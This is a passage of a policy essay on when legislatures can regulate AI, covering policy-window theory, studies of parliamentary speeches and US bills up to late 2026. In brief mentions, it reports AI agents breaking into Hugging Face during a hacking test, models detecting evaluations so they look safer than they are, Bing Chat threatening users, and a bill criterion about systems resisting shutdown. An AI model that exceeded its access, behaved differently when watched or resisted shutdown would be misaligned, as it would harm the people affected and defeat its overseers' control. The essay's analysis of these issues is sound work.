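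Some people would resolve the dilemma by asking for more evidence first. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. In 2024, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani wrote that governments should have strong evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

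Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies know the most about their own systems and have reasons to keep quiet. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Where the law doesn't require companies to record the dangers of their products, lawyers also advise against it, because an injured customer could use the documents in court.

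A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. The California report describes new evidence that AI models can often detect when someone is testing them, which could make them look safer in tests than they are in use. If so, more testing would not necessarily give legislators a more accurate picture of how safe the models are.

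Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive law, but it is a reason to pass a process law sooner, because that law would produce the missing evidence.

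They propose fifteen measures of this second kind. For example, developers would register their most advanced systems, publish risk assessments, let outsiders check them, report serious incidents and explain how they would shut a system down. The law would protect employees who reported violations. Courts could compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, which would give every company a reason to keep up with the most careful one.

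Casper and colleagues answer two objections to reporting rules. The first is that the paperwork is a burden, and they reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. The second is that reporting rules will lead to stricter laws. They accept that this could happen, but only if legislators conclude from the reports that stricter laws are necessary, and they see no reason to keep such information from a democracy.

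They also compare today's calls for more evidence with very similar statements from the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In the 1960s and again around 1990, opponents of regulation said the science was too uncertain to justify action. The comparison shows that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, but not that any particular person who demands it today is wrong or insincere. The dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels also turned out to be real, whereas in the dispute over DNA research, further evidence suggested that the early fears were exaggerated.

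#### The California report on timing

The disagreement is narrower than the rhetoric makes it sound. Bommasani became one of the California report's two lead writers, and several of his 2024 co-authors also worked on it. The report accepts predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence and recommends rules that make companies disclose more. Like Casado, it also recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk.

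Its argument for acting early relies heavily on the example of the internet. In 1976, when the network was still a small government project, an academic article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security. Policymakers kept responding to individual incidents. By 2002, when a study for the American military looked at the problem again, companies, service providers and millions of users depended on the old design, and it was too late to secure its foundations. The report cites an estimate that the resulting losses to consumers are 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP a year.

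This is a good example of Collingridge's dilemma, but it does not prove that an early law would have done more good than harm. According to the report, the same early design choices also made the internet's enormous benefits possible. Strict government security rules in 1976 might have prevented some of the crime but also limited the internet's growth.

The report's tobacco case shows that an early law can delay stronger regulation. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. In 1966 the first federal regulation required cigarette packs to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this weak warning and against stronger ones, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. The federal rule also overrode tougher state measures. A legislature that acts early may therefore pass a law that achieves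 little and lose its chance to pass a better one.

The report did not endorse any bill, though California passed a law on frontier AI three months later. Its case for urgency depends on whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, which the report treats as uncertain. If they are, it argues, doing nothing now would have extremely serious consequences.

### The case against early, AI-specific laws

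Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks that new technologies rarely need new laws. In his view, courts can apply the existing law of fraud, negligence, contracts and defective products to AI, as they did with earlier inventions. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that legislators have repeatedly panicked about new technology, from the printing press to comic books, and that the laws they passed in response rarely aged well.

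Dickinson first argues that legislators are unlikely to know enough to regulate AI well. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that much of what a planner needs to know is scattered among people dealing with their own circumstances. To regulate self-driving cars well, legislators would need to understand the sensors, but also how much risk people in different places accept and what they would give up for convenience. Dickinson points out that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is healthy after at least a century of interest in the question, and he sees little hope that legislators can judge generative AI correctly within a few years. A wrong guess in a statute also binds everyone, unlike a company's wrong guess, which costs that company money.

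Dickinson's second argument is that large companies will shape the law to suit themselves, because legislators who do not understand a technology have to ask the people who build it. His main example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators passed it in a hurry to prevent voters from adopting a stricter version by ballot, and they relied partly on language from lobbyists. Large technology companies could also afford to comply more easily than small ones. If complying with an AI law costs every developer $2 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent of its revenue on compliance, while one with $10 million spends 20 percent. Dickinson concedes that the privacy law expanded people's rights.

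Third, regulatory errors last because American agencies must follow so many procedures to change a rule, and expect so many lawsuits, that they often leave outdated rules in place. A rule aimed at one kind of software may be useless by the time it takes effect. Courts are more flexible because they work with broad standards, such as reasonable care, which they can apply to facts nobody foresaw. Dickinson therefore wants innovation to be legal by default until it is shown to cause harm.

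In terms of the calculation above, Dickinson believes that C is large and that q is close to 100 percent. A high q is plausible for the harms he discusses, which include defamation by chatbots, deepfakes and deceptive website designs, because the victim can sue, the court can award damages, and the next company will be more careful. For a catastrophe, q could be far lower. No company could compensate the families of 800 million people, and a court can do nothing about copies of a model on private computers in other countries. A developer that could never pay for such a disaster also has less reason to spend money preventing it.

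Lawsuits can discourage innovation too. An earlier draft by Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Companies may hold back when they cannot predict how a court will rule, just as they may under a strict statute.

The argument about lobbying is harder to answer because it applies whenever legislators act. If they act now, they know little and must rely on the companies. If they wait, they may know more, but the companies will probably be richer and more voters will depend on their products. Process regulation helps in part by giving officials information that companies would otherwise control. It does not remove the advantage of large companies, although a law can exempt developers whose training runs fall below a certain size or cost.

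Legislators can also make an early law easier to correct. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) mention expiry dates, broad wording that is not tied to one technology, and supervised trials in which companies test products with a regulator's help. But the 29 European AI experts they surveyed in 2024 agreed that a law's durability would probably depend less on its technical details than on how well authorities enforced it. The panel was small and included very few people from industry. Still, its view points to a delay that is easy to overlook in Barnett's timetable. An agency also needs time to hire inspectors and learn what to look for, so a law passed just before the technical window closes could be too late.

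## What can legislative debate tell us about a policy window?

A policy window depends on what legislators want and can agree on, unlike Barnett's technical window, which depends on chips and training methods that engineers can track. Nobody can measure legislators' views directly, but speeches, hearings and bills leave a public record. If the window for AI law is closing, that record should show signs of it, and two older models of politics suggest which signs to look for.

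### How a window opens and closes

Kingdon's model, published in 1984, has three streams: problems, policy and politics. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applies it to American AI policy and explains what affects each one. In the problem stream, people can become convinced that a problem needs solving after a focusing event (a sudden, visible event such as a disaster), a worsening statistic or news that an existing programme is failing. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often long before any politician asks for one. The proposals that survive look workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on them. The political stream includes public opinion, interest groups and the make-up of the government.

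Somebody has to bring the three streams together, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. For example, a senator's adviser might spend years on a plan to make companies report AI accidents. If a serious accident happens just after an election has produced a sympathetic majority, the adviser can offer the plan as the answer. If nobody has a plan ready, news coverage of the accident may end before anyone drafts a bill.

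In Kingdon's account, a window can close because legislators think they have solved the problem, or because they tried and failed to pass a law and do not want to spend more effort on it. It can also close because the people who cared about the subject have lost office.

The economist Anthony Downs had described a slower process in 1972, which he called the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

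1. A problem exists and worries experts, but the public pays little attention.
2. An event alarms the public, which feels confident that a solution is within reach.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another problem takes over.
5. The problem receives only occasional attention, but the laws and agencies that date from the peak keep working.

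Downs argues that public attention to a problem normally fades, so what a legislature passes before the third stage matters a great deal. Kingdon's model leaves more room for a second chance, since an election can suddenly reopen a window.

Together, the two models suggest five signs that a policy window is closing, though each sign can also be explained without the window closing. In the table below, a frame is the aspect of a subject that a speaker emphasizes.

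| Sign | Why it might mean the window is closing | What else might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer speeches | Legislators have moved on to other problems | They have just passed a law |
| The frame shifts from danger to cost or competition | Fewer members see a reason for restrictions | Members have a real bill in front of them and are discussing its price |
| The parties move apart | No bill can win votes from both sides | One party has enough votes to act alone |
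| More bills stall | Party leaders will not give them time | Enthusiastic members are introducing more bills |
| Amendments weaken the bills | Supporters are losing ground | Supporters are winning the last few votes they need |

The fourth row is easy to misread. If Congress passed 3 of 50 AI bills in one term and 3 of 150 in the next, the success rate would fall from 6 to 2 percent, even though Congress had passed just as many laws and its members had become more interested in the subject.

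### Would these signs have worked for climate change?

Climate change offers a test case because more of its outcome is known. In *‘Time to Wake Up’*, Guber, Bohr and Dunlap (2020) collected all 5,707 speeches on the floor of the US Congress from 1996 to 2015 that contained "climate change", "global warming" or "greenhouse gas". They kept only the 2,727 that used such terms at least twice, because many speeches mentioned the subject only in passing.

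The number of speeches peaked between 2007 and 2009. The busiest week of the twenty years came in June 2008, when the Senate debated a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. This attention did not lead to a law, so it was not a reliable sign of an open policy window. Petrol cost nearly $4 a gallon, and many Democrats did not want to raise their voters' energy bills. They stayed largely silent on the bill, though most of their party's leaders supported it, while Republicans attacked it. The House passed a similar bill in 2009, with eight Republican votes, but the Senate never held a final vote on it.

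Democrats then spoke about the climate much less for several years. Newspaper coverage and public concern fell too, as Downs's model would predict. The parties had used similar language in 1996, but Guber and colleagues show that their language diverged over the next two decades. Democrats talked more about extreme weather, health and green jobs, and Republicans about the cost of regulation and the value of fossil fuels.

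Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, extend the record to cover 1994 to 2023. They trained a language model to recognise contrarian claims, including attacks on both climate science and climate policy. Republicans were about 12 times as likely as Democrats to make such claims, and a growing share of speeches criticised the cost of solutions. Fossil fuel employment in a member's district also helped to predict whether that member made contrarian claims.

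Someone who checked the five signs at the end of 2010 would have found fewer speeches, a shift towards cost, a widening party gap and a stalled bill, and concluded that the window had closed. They would have been right for more than eleven years. But in August 2022, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, without a single Republican vote. Nobody could have predicted this from the speeches. Democrats had narrowly won control of both chambers and used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. They also had a different proposal, which paid companies and households to use clean energy instead of capping emissions.

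In July 2025 a Republican Congress passed an act that removes or rapidly phases out most of the law's tax credits for clean energy and electric vehicles, as Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported.

The signs were therefore a good indication that a law with support from both parties had become unlikely, but they could not be used to predict when one party would gain the power to act alone. If AI follows the same course, a law could still pass after party lines harden, but its passage would depend on a single election, and it could be reversed after the next one.

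### Counting speeches

Even the number of speeches can be a misleading measure of interest. In April 2012 Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator, began giving weekly climate speeches to a nearly empty chamber because his party had gone quiet on the subject. From then until 2015 he gave 32 percent of all Democratic climate speeches in the Senate, so much of the recovery in the total came from one senator.

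Guber and colleagues also cite research showing that members speak more when their party is in the minority or when their own views are extreme. They use speeches to reach voters, donors and journalists. Members who have the votes to pass or block a bill may have less reason to talk about it. A sudden silence among a bill's nominal supporters, as in June 2008, can therefore be more informative than speeches by its advocates.

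A keyword search can find a speech without showing what it means. One Republican congressman told the House about a round of golf in Texas during which the temperature fell from 90 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit, and joked that Democrats would blame George W. Bush for this climate change. The speech made no scientific claim, but it argued against taking the subject seriously. Guber and colleagues found a group of such anecdotes, but their software recognised it only by ordinary words such as "thing" and "went", so they had to read the speeches to work out what the group had in common.

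Because the software sorts speeches by vocabulary, it may also put a Democrat who rebuts a denial of climate science in the same category as the Republican who made it. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identifying Partisan Framing of Climate Change* (Van Matre, Krakoff and Fullerton) tries a more sensitive method on speeches from 1987 to 2017. It compares the words each party uses around the same term.

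A study of more than 13,000 messages that members of Congress posted on X in 2021 found a large "murky middle" between obstructing climate action and advocating it, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026). Conservative members often accepted that the climate was changing but stressed the cost of acting or said other countries should go first. AI debates are likely to include a similar group, because a member can call the dangers serious and still oppose every bill by arguing that China would gain from it.

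### Are parliaments losing interest in AI?

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), the largest study of AI in legislatures, suggests the opposite. It covers 1,514,950 speeches that members of 33 national parliaments gave between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for terms related to AI and automation in each language narrowed these to 19,411. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model that was not told the speakers' parties, classified 5,317 of them as connecting AI with work. Its classifications matched a human reader's in 97.8 percent of a sample of 538 speeches.

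The study reports AI's share of all speeches and the share of AI speeches that are about work. Multiplying the two gives the second row of this table, and subtracting that result from AI's share of all speeches gives the third.

| Share of all speeches | 2023 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and related technology | 1.06% | 1.70% |
| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| AI and anything else | 0.87% | 1.13% |

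Attention to AI rose by 60 percent in about three years, so the first sign of a closing window, a fall in attention, is missing. But speeches about AI and work account for about three-fifths of the increase. Their share of all speeches tripled, while the share of other AI speeches grew by less than a third.

Any speech about extinction that did not mention jobs would fall in the last row, along with speeches on deepfakes, military drones and any other topic the search terms picked up. Chueri and Törnberg did not analyse those speeches further. Their study therefore cannot show whether members talk more or less about catastrophic risk than they did in 2023, and its results are not evidence about extinction.

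Legislative debate shows what legislators want to do about AI at work. Of the responses they proposed, 55.2 percent would promote or invest in AI, 21.8 percent would regulate or restrict it, 20.6 percent would train people, and 2.3 percent would compensate those who lose out. The largest group of calls for regulation, 36.1 percent, concerned copyright and the protection of artists and the media rather than safety.

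The parties disagree mainly about whether AI is a threat. Radical-left parties described it as a threat to workers in about nine out of ten speeches that took a clear view. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties called it an opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of theirs. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often, but proposed promoting AI more often than restricting it.

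This makes strict laws harder to pass, because the parties that most favour restriction are usually small. Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government spoke more favourably about AI than opposition parties, even after accounting for ideology and country. That might mean parties become less interested in regulation once they are responsible for the economy, but the comparison does not track the same party before and after it takes office.

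Chueri and Törnberg combine all the years when they compare parties, so their results show how far apart the parties are but not whether the gap is growing. Views about jobs also don't necessarily carry over to catastrophic risk. A conservative who welcomes AI in offices might still support strict controls on models that can design viruses.

### What did American politicians say before and after ChatGPT?

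We can only judge whether the framing of AI has shifted if we know how it was framed before. Schiff analysed 63 documents on AI strategy that the US government published or selected between 2016 and 2020, before chatbots became popular. They discussed ethics surprisingly often. But the events and statistics they cited to show why AI mattered were nearly always about economic growth or rivalry with other countries. Most of the solutions were conventional too, such as more research money, more skilled workers and better access to data.

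Schiff suggests that the ethical concerns led to so few proposals because problems such as privacy seemed to have technical fixes, and because reducing inequality would have required changes that many American politicians reject. He concludes that the window was "not yet closed" and that people with concrete plans might find a willing audience.

His study is useful mainly as a baseline. Economic and military competition was already the dominant frame ten years ago, so senators' talk in 2026 of beating China doesn't show that competition has pushed safety aside. Only an increase in that framing would be a sign that the policy window is closing.

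In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead it.

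The belief that AI is inevitable matters most for a policy window. William Dally, chief scientist at the chip company NVIDIA, said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI development to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". In Kingdon's terms, a pause then fails in the policy stream because legislators consider it unworkable. Nobody drafts a bill, so researchers have no vote to count.

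Leach thinks the industry contradicts itself by calling AI unstoppable and also so fragile that strict rules would ruin it. But both claims could be true, because American rules might hold back American companies without stopping developers elsewhere. Whether that would happen depends on what other governments do, so the risk is as much a reason to seek an agreement with them as a reason not to regulate.

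Her thematic analysis shows that several senators called AI inevitable, but not how many did or how often. Senators could also reject a pause and still support regulation. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of powerful models to get a licence.

The witnesses also don't represent the range of opinion about AI, because the committee's leaders choose them. Leach writes that ten of 16 participants represented industry, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. It puts eight of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings only under the technology industry. Adding Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom she lists under both universities and industry, would make ten, but both are well-known critics of how companies develop AI. Industry was the largest group, but it made up a smaller share of the witnesses than she suggests.

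In an informal survey, an independent analyst tried to cover every member of Congress instead of a few committees. One language model searched the web for each member's statements about AI, and another scored them. The search found nothing substantial from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members seemed to take the idea of human-level AI seriously. They came from both parties, although most of those who were most worried about human extinction were Democrats. Members of both parties talked about China, but the most conservative were more likely to treat it as the only thing that mattered.

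The analyst warned that summaries of people's beliefs are subjective, politicians change their minds, the scores are noisy and AI wrote much of the code. Spot checks found few errors in the quotations, but nobody has compared the scores with human readers' judgements on a large sample, as Chueri and Törnberg did with theirs. The survey is a reasonable guide to which members have spoken about extreme risks, but it describes one moment, so it cannot show whether their number is rising.

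### Do AI bills stall more often than other bills?

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin tried to measure this in a 2025 poster for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They collected 150 bills on AI that members of Congress had introduced between 2017 and August 2025. They defined a bill's "action rate" as follows:

action rate = (bills passed + bills declined) ÷ bills proposed

The poster reports an action rate of 4.23 percent for AI bills and 6.25 percent for all bills. Rejected bills count as action, so the rate measures how often Congress reaches a decision, and the share of bills that became law is smaller. A chart on the same poster shows three bills passed, none of them about AI safety, and one declined, which is four out of 150, or 2.7 percent. The poster does not explain why this differs from the 4.23 percent, and the categories in the chart add up to only 146 bills.

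Even if the published rates are right, they differ by only about three bills. Congress would have decided about nine of the 150 AI bills if it had treated them like any others, and at the published rate of 4.23 percent it decided about six. That difference is too small to show that AI bills fare worse than bills on other subjects. The poster also does not compare earlier years with later ones, so it gives no evidence that the prospects for AI bills are getting worse.

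The count probably also understates what Congress does. Legislators often copy a short bill into a much larger one, such as the annual defence act, and the original never leaves committee. Bills from 2025 also had more than a year left to pass when the count ended.

The more useful finding is that 89 of the bills, or 59.3 percent, stopped in committee. A committee chair can stop a bill without a debate or a vote by never scheduling it, and most of the speeches that researchers count come from the chamber floor. The decisive choice on most of the AI bills therefore left almost no public record.

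Khan and colleagues also conclude that bills with more sponsors are more likely to stall. But they tested twelve factors, and with that many, at least one will often look important by chance. They say they corrected for this. If the reported p-value of 0.027 does not already include the correction, however, the result would not pass the usual one, which requires a value below about 0.004 for twelve tests.

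State legislatures pass more AI laws, so they offer better data. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes a study of 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022. States were less likely to adopt an AI law when inflation or unemployment rose, perhaps because legislators feared blame for harming the economy. States under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt one. Democrats also gave more support to bills that protect consumers, for example from biased hiring software, but he found no clear party difference on bills that promote the industry.

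Parinandi said that legislators were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem" rather than as a threat of mass unemployment or extinction. His data end just as ChatGPT appeared, so they describe the period before most politicians had a view on AI. But if the link with the economy still holds, a recession could close a policy window for reasons unrelated to AI's dangers. He also expects more debate if AI begins to threaten well-paid office workers, who have more political influence than the factory workers that earlier machines replaced.

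Amendments remain the least studied of the five signs. Someone has to read each version of a bill and judge whether a change weakened it, rather than just count the amendments. The reasons for a change are usually private. If a senator removes a licensing requirement, the public record shows the new text, but not whether a company threatened to leave the state or a colleague offered a vote in return.

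### Two deadlines

Several people and organisations have put a date on the claim that time is running out. Two of the clearest dates fall in 2026.

#### Anthropic's eighteen months

On 31 October 2024 the AI company Anthropic wrote in *The case for targeted regulation* that governments should act "in the next eighteen months" because the window for preventing risks was "closing fast". That period ended on 30 April 2026. Anthropic wanted simple laws that would make developers publish their safety policies and risk test results, and give them reasons to make those policies effective. It preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would act fast enough, so it suggested state laws as a backstop.

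By the deadline, California and New York had passed laws requiring safety disclosures from the largest developers, and European duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply, so governments had met part of Anthropic's request. Congress had passed no comparable law, so Anthropic's forecast about it was correct. A company that already publishes a safety policy can benefit from a law that makes its competitors do the same, but that does not affect whether the forecast was correct.

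Anthropic's claim about the window is much harder to assess, because the company did not say what would become impossible in May 2026. It kept asking for laws, and for stricter ones. By June, according to Developments Today's *Anthropic is shifting from transparency to enforcement*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that transparency was no longer enough and calling for compulsory audits and a government agency with the power to block dangerous systems. He evidently thought a law could still be passed.

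The same article includes an older forecast that is easier to check. Anthropic wrote that it had warned in 2023 that frontier models might pose real risks in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years, or by about the end of 2026. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports the forecast about hacking. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, because language models did not raise novices' success rate in Active Site's laboratory trial.

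#### Red lines by the end of 2026

The second date comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award. It urges governments to agree on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to have the agreement working, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers launched it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They gave examples of red lines, including bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, but did not insist on particular ones.

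With weeks to go, governments are nowhere near such an agreement:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 September | The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, is still calling for international red lines |
| 22 September | President Trump tells the UN that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI |
| 21 November | Talks on autonomous weapons end without a commitment to binding rules |
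| 23 November | At a summit on AI safety, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calls for an international framework |
| 24 November | News reports say he wants safeguards within a year |

The first two entries come from *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026). The last two come from *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (WAM, 2026) and *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 2026).

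The weapons talks are the most telling case because they concerned one of the campaign's own examples, which diplomats had been discussing for more than a decade. Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them, and most countries supported work towards a treaty. But the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Campaigners said Russia, the United States and other military powers had blocked stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

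Governments had agreed to some red lines before the campaign began. The campaign points out that the United States and China agreed to keep nuclear launch decisions away from AI, and that UNESCO's 193 member states rejected the use of AI for mass surveillance. Neither commitment has the enforcement that the campaign demands. Unless something unexpected happens in December, governments will miss the deadline.

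A missed deadline does not prove that the window has closed, because the campaign's date was a demand, and Guterres has already replaced it with a later one. A real forecast would have to make a claim that could turn out false, such as "AI's share of speeches in these 33 parliaments will be lower in 2028 than in 2026" or "no country will give an agency the power to block the release of an AI model before 2029". Researchers could check the first with Chueri and Törnberg's method and the second by reading the laws.

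## What have debates in the US Congress shown since 2023?

The United States has most of the leading AI developers and most of the world's advanced chips, so Congress could regulate more of frontier AI than any other legislature. Its members have debated the dangers of AI since 2023, but by 4 December 2026 they had passed no law requiring frontier developers to test their models or report on the models' safety.

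### 2023 and 2024: the printing press or the atom bomb

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley, its leading Republican, asked whether AI would turn out to be more like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power to ordinary people, or the atom bomb, whose consequences still haunt the world.

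Altman favoured a new agency that would license the most capable models. He mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent for international rules. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, compared AI with medicines, which companies cannot sell in the United States before a safety review. Congress could have acted more easily on Marcus's comparison than on Altman's, because a drug regulator needs no treaty. Hawley's question showed how much might be at stake but didn't suggest any particular law. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed licences that September, but the Senate never voted on their proposal.

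The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, tried to build support from both parties before anyone wrote a bill. He held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from technology executives and researchers. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a road map that recommended at least $32 billion for AI innovation outside defence. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026), like the road map itself, gives this as an annual sum, while WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* spreads it over three years. One forum covered "doomsday scenarios", but the road map's material mentions existential risk only once.

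Bills on deceptive AI in elections, political advertising, high-risk AI and personal data all failed in those two years, although each had supporters in both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from the talks. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the closed meetings, because neither the press nor the public could learn what the proposals were or why they mattered. They had asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold the meetings in public. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Hawley and Blumenthal held their hearings in public and their proposal failed too.

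### 2025: China and the fight over state laws

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both chambers, and he soon rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight. The debate in Congress shifted too, and in May the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on winning the AI race. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked Altman what would happen if the United States required AI developers to get government approval before releasing a model. Altman, who had recommended licences two years earlier, said that would be disastrous.

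In April 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The act addressed a harm with identifiable victims, many of them teenagers, and cost AI developers very little. A law against catastrophic risk would cost developers more and address a harm that has no identifiable victims.

The main dispute of 2025 was over preemption, where a federal law or order overrides state laws. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

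The vote shows that Congress was unwilling to stop states from regulating AI while it had no rules of its own to offer instead. It does not show that all 99 senators wanted strict rules. Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort against it, was concerned about children and musicians rather than extinction.

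President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state laws. None of these steps was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

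Supporters of preemption often argue that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in the race with China. The administration's chip policy fits this argument poorly, because a government that feared losing its lead would presumably worry about selling chips to China at least as much as about safety reports. In the same month as the order, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then.

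### The FRONTIER Act and the Hugging Face breach

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a plan for a national AI law that would block some state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). They introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

The bill would require developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to publish a safety framework, report incidents and submit to independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", even one that a company uses only internally. That power makes the bill, which had a Republican sponsor, much stricter than a reporting law.

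From 11 to 13 July, between the plan and the bill, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had taken part. The breach was a focusing event in Kingdon's sense. It gave Obernolte and Trahan a problem to attach their plan to, but it did not inspire the FRONTIER Act, since they had published the plan five weeks before.

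The breach had no immediate effect on the rest of Congress either. The surge of speeches and bills came in September, after OpenAI and outside investigators had published their reports on the attack. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate the pace of its work. Senators were therefore responding to a series of events over two months, and nobody can tell how much effect the breach would have had without the warnings from insiders.

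The White House could quickly pause risky virus research in 2014 because the federal government was funding it. The government doesn't fund OpenAI's models, so a binding rule for them would probably need an act of Congress, or at least a president who wanted such a rule.

### The bills of September 2026

By the middle of September members had several proposals to choose from, and more followed.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | The government's part |
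|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | Commerce Department could suspend a model |
| Testing bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Energy Department would run the programme |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Require a "kill switch" in advanced models | None in using the switch, which the company would control |
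| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require developers to be able to shut their systems down | Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | The pause would last until a new federal agency existed |
| Commerce Committee bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Build on an earlier bill about innovation and accountability | Not public by mid-September |

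The scope of the superintelligence ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to switch the system off. A ban based only on the ability to get into secured systems without permission would already have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

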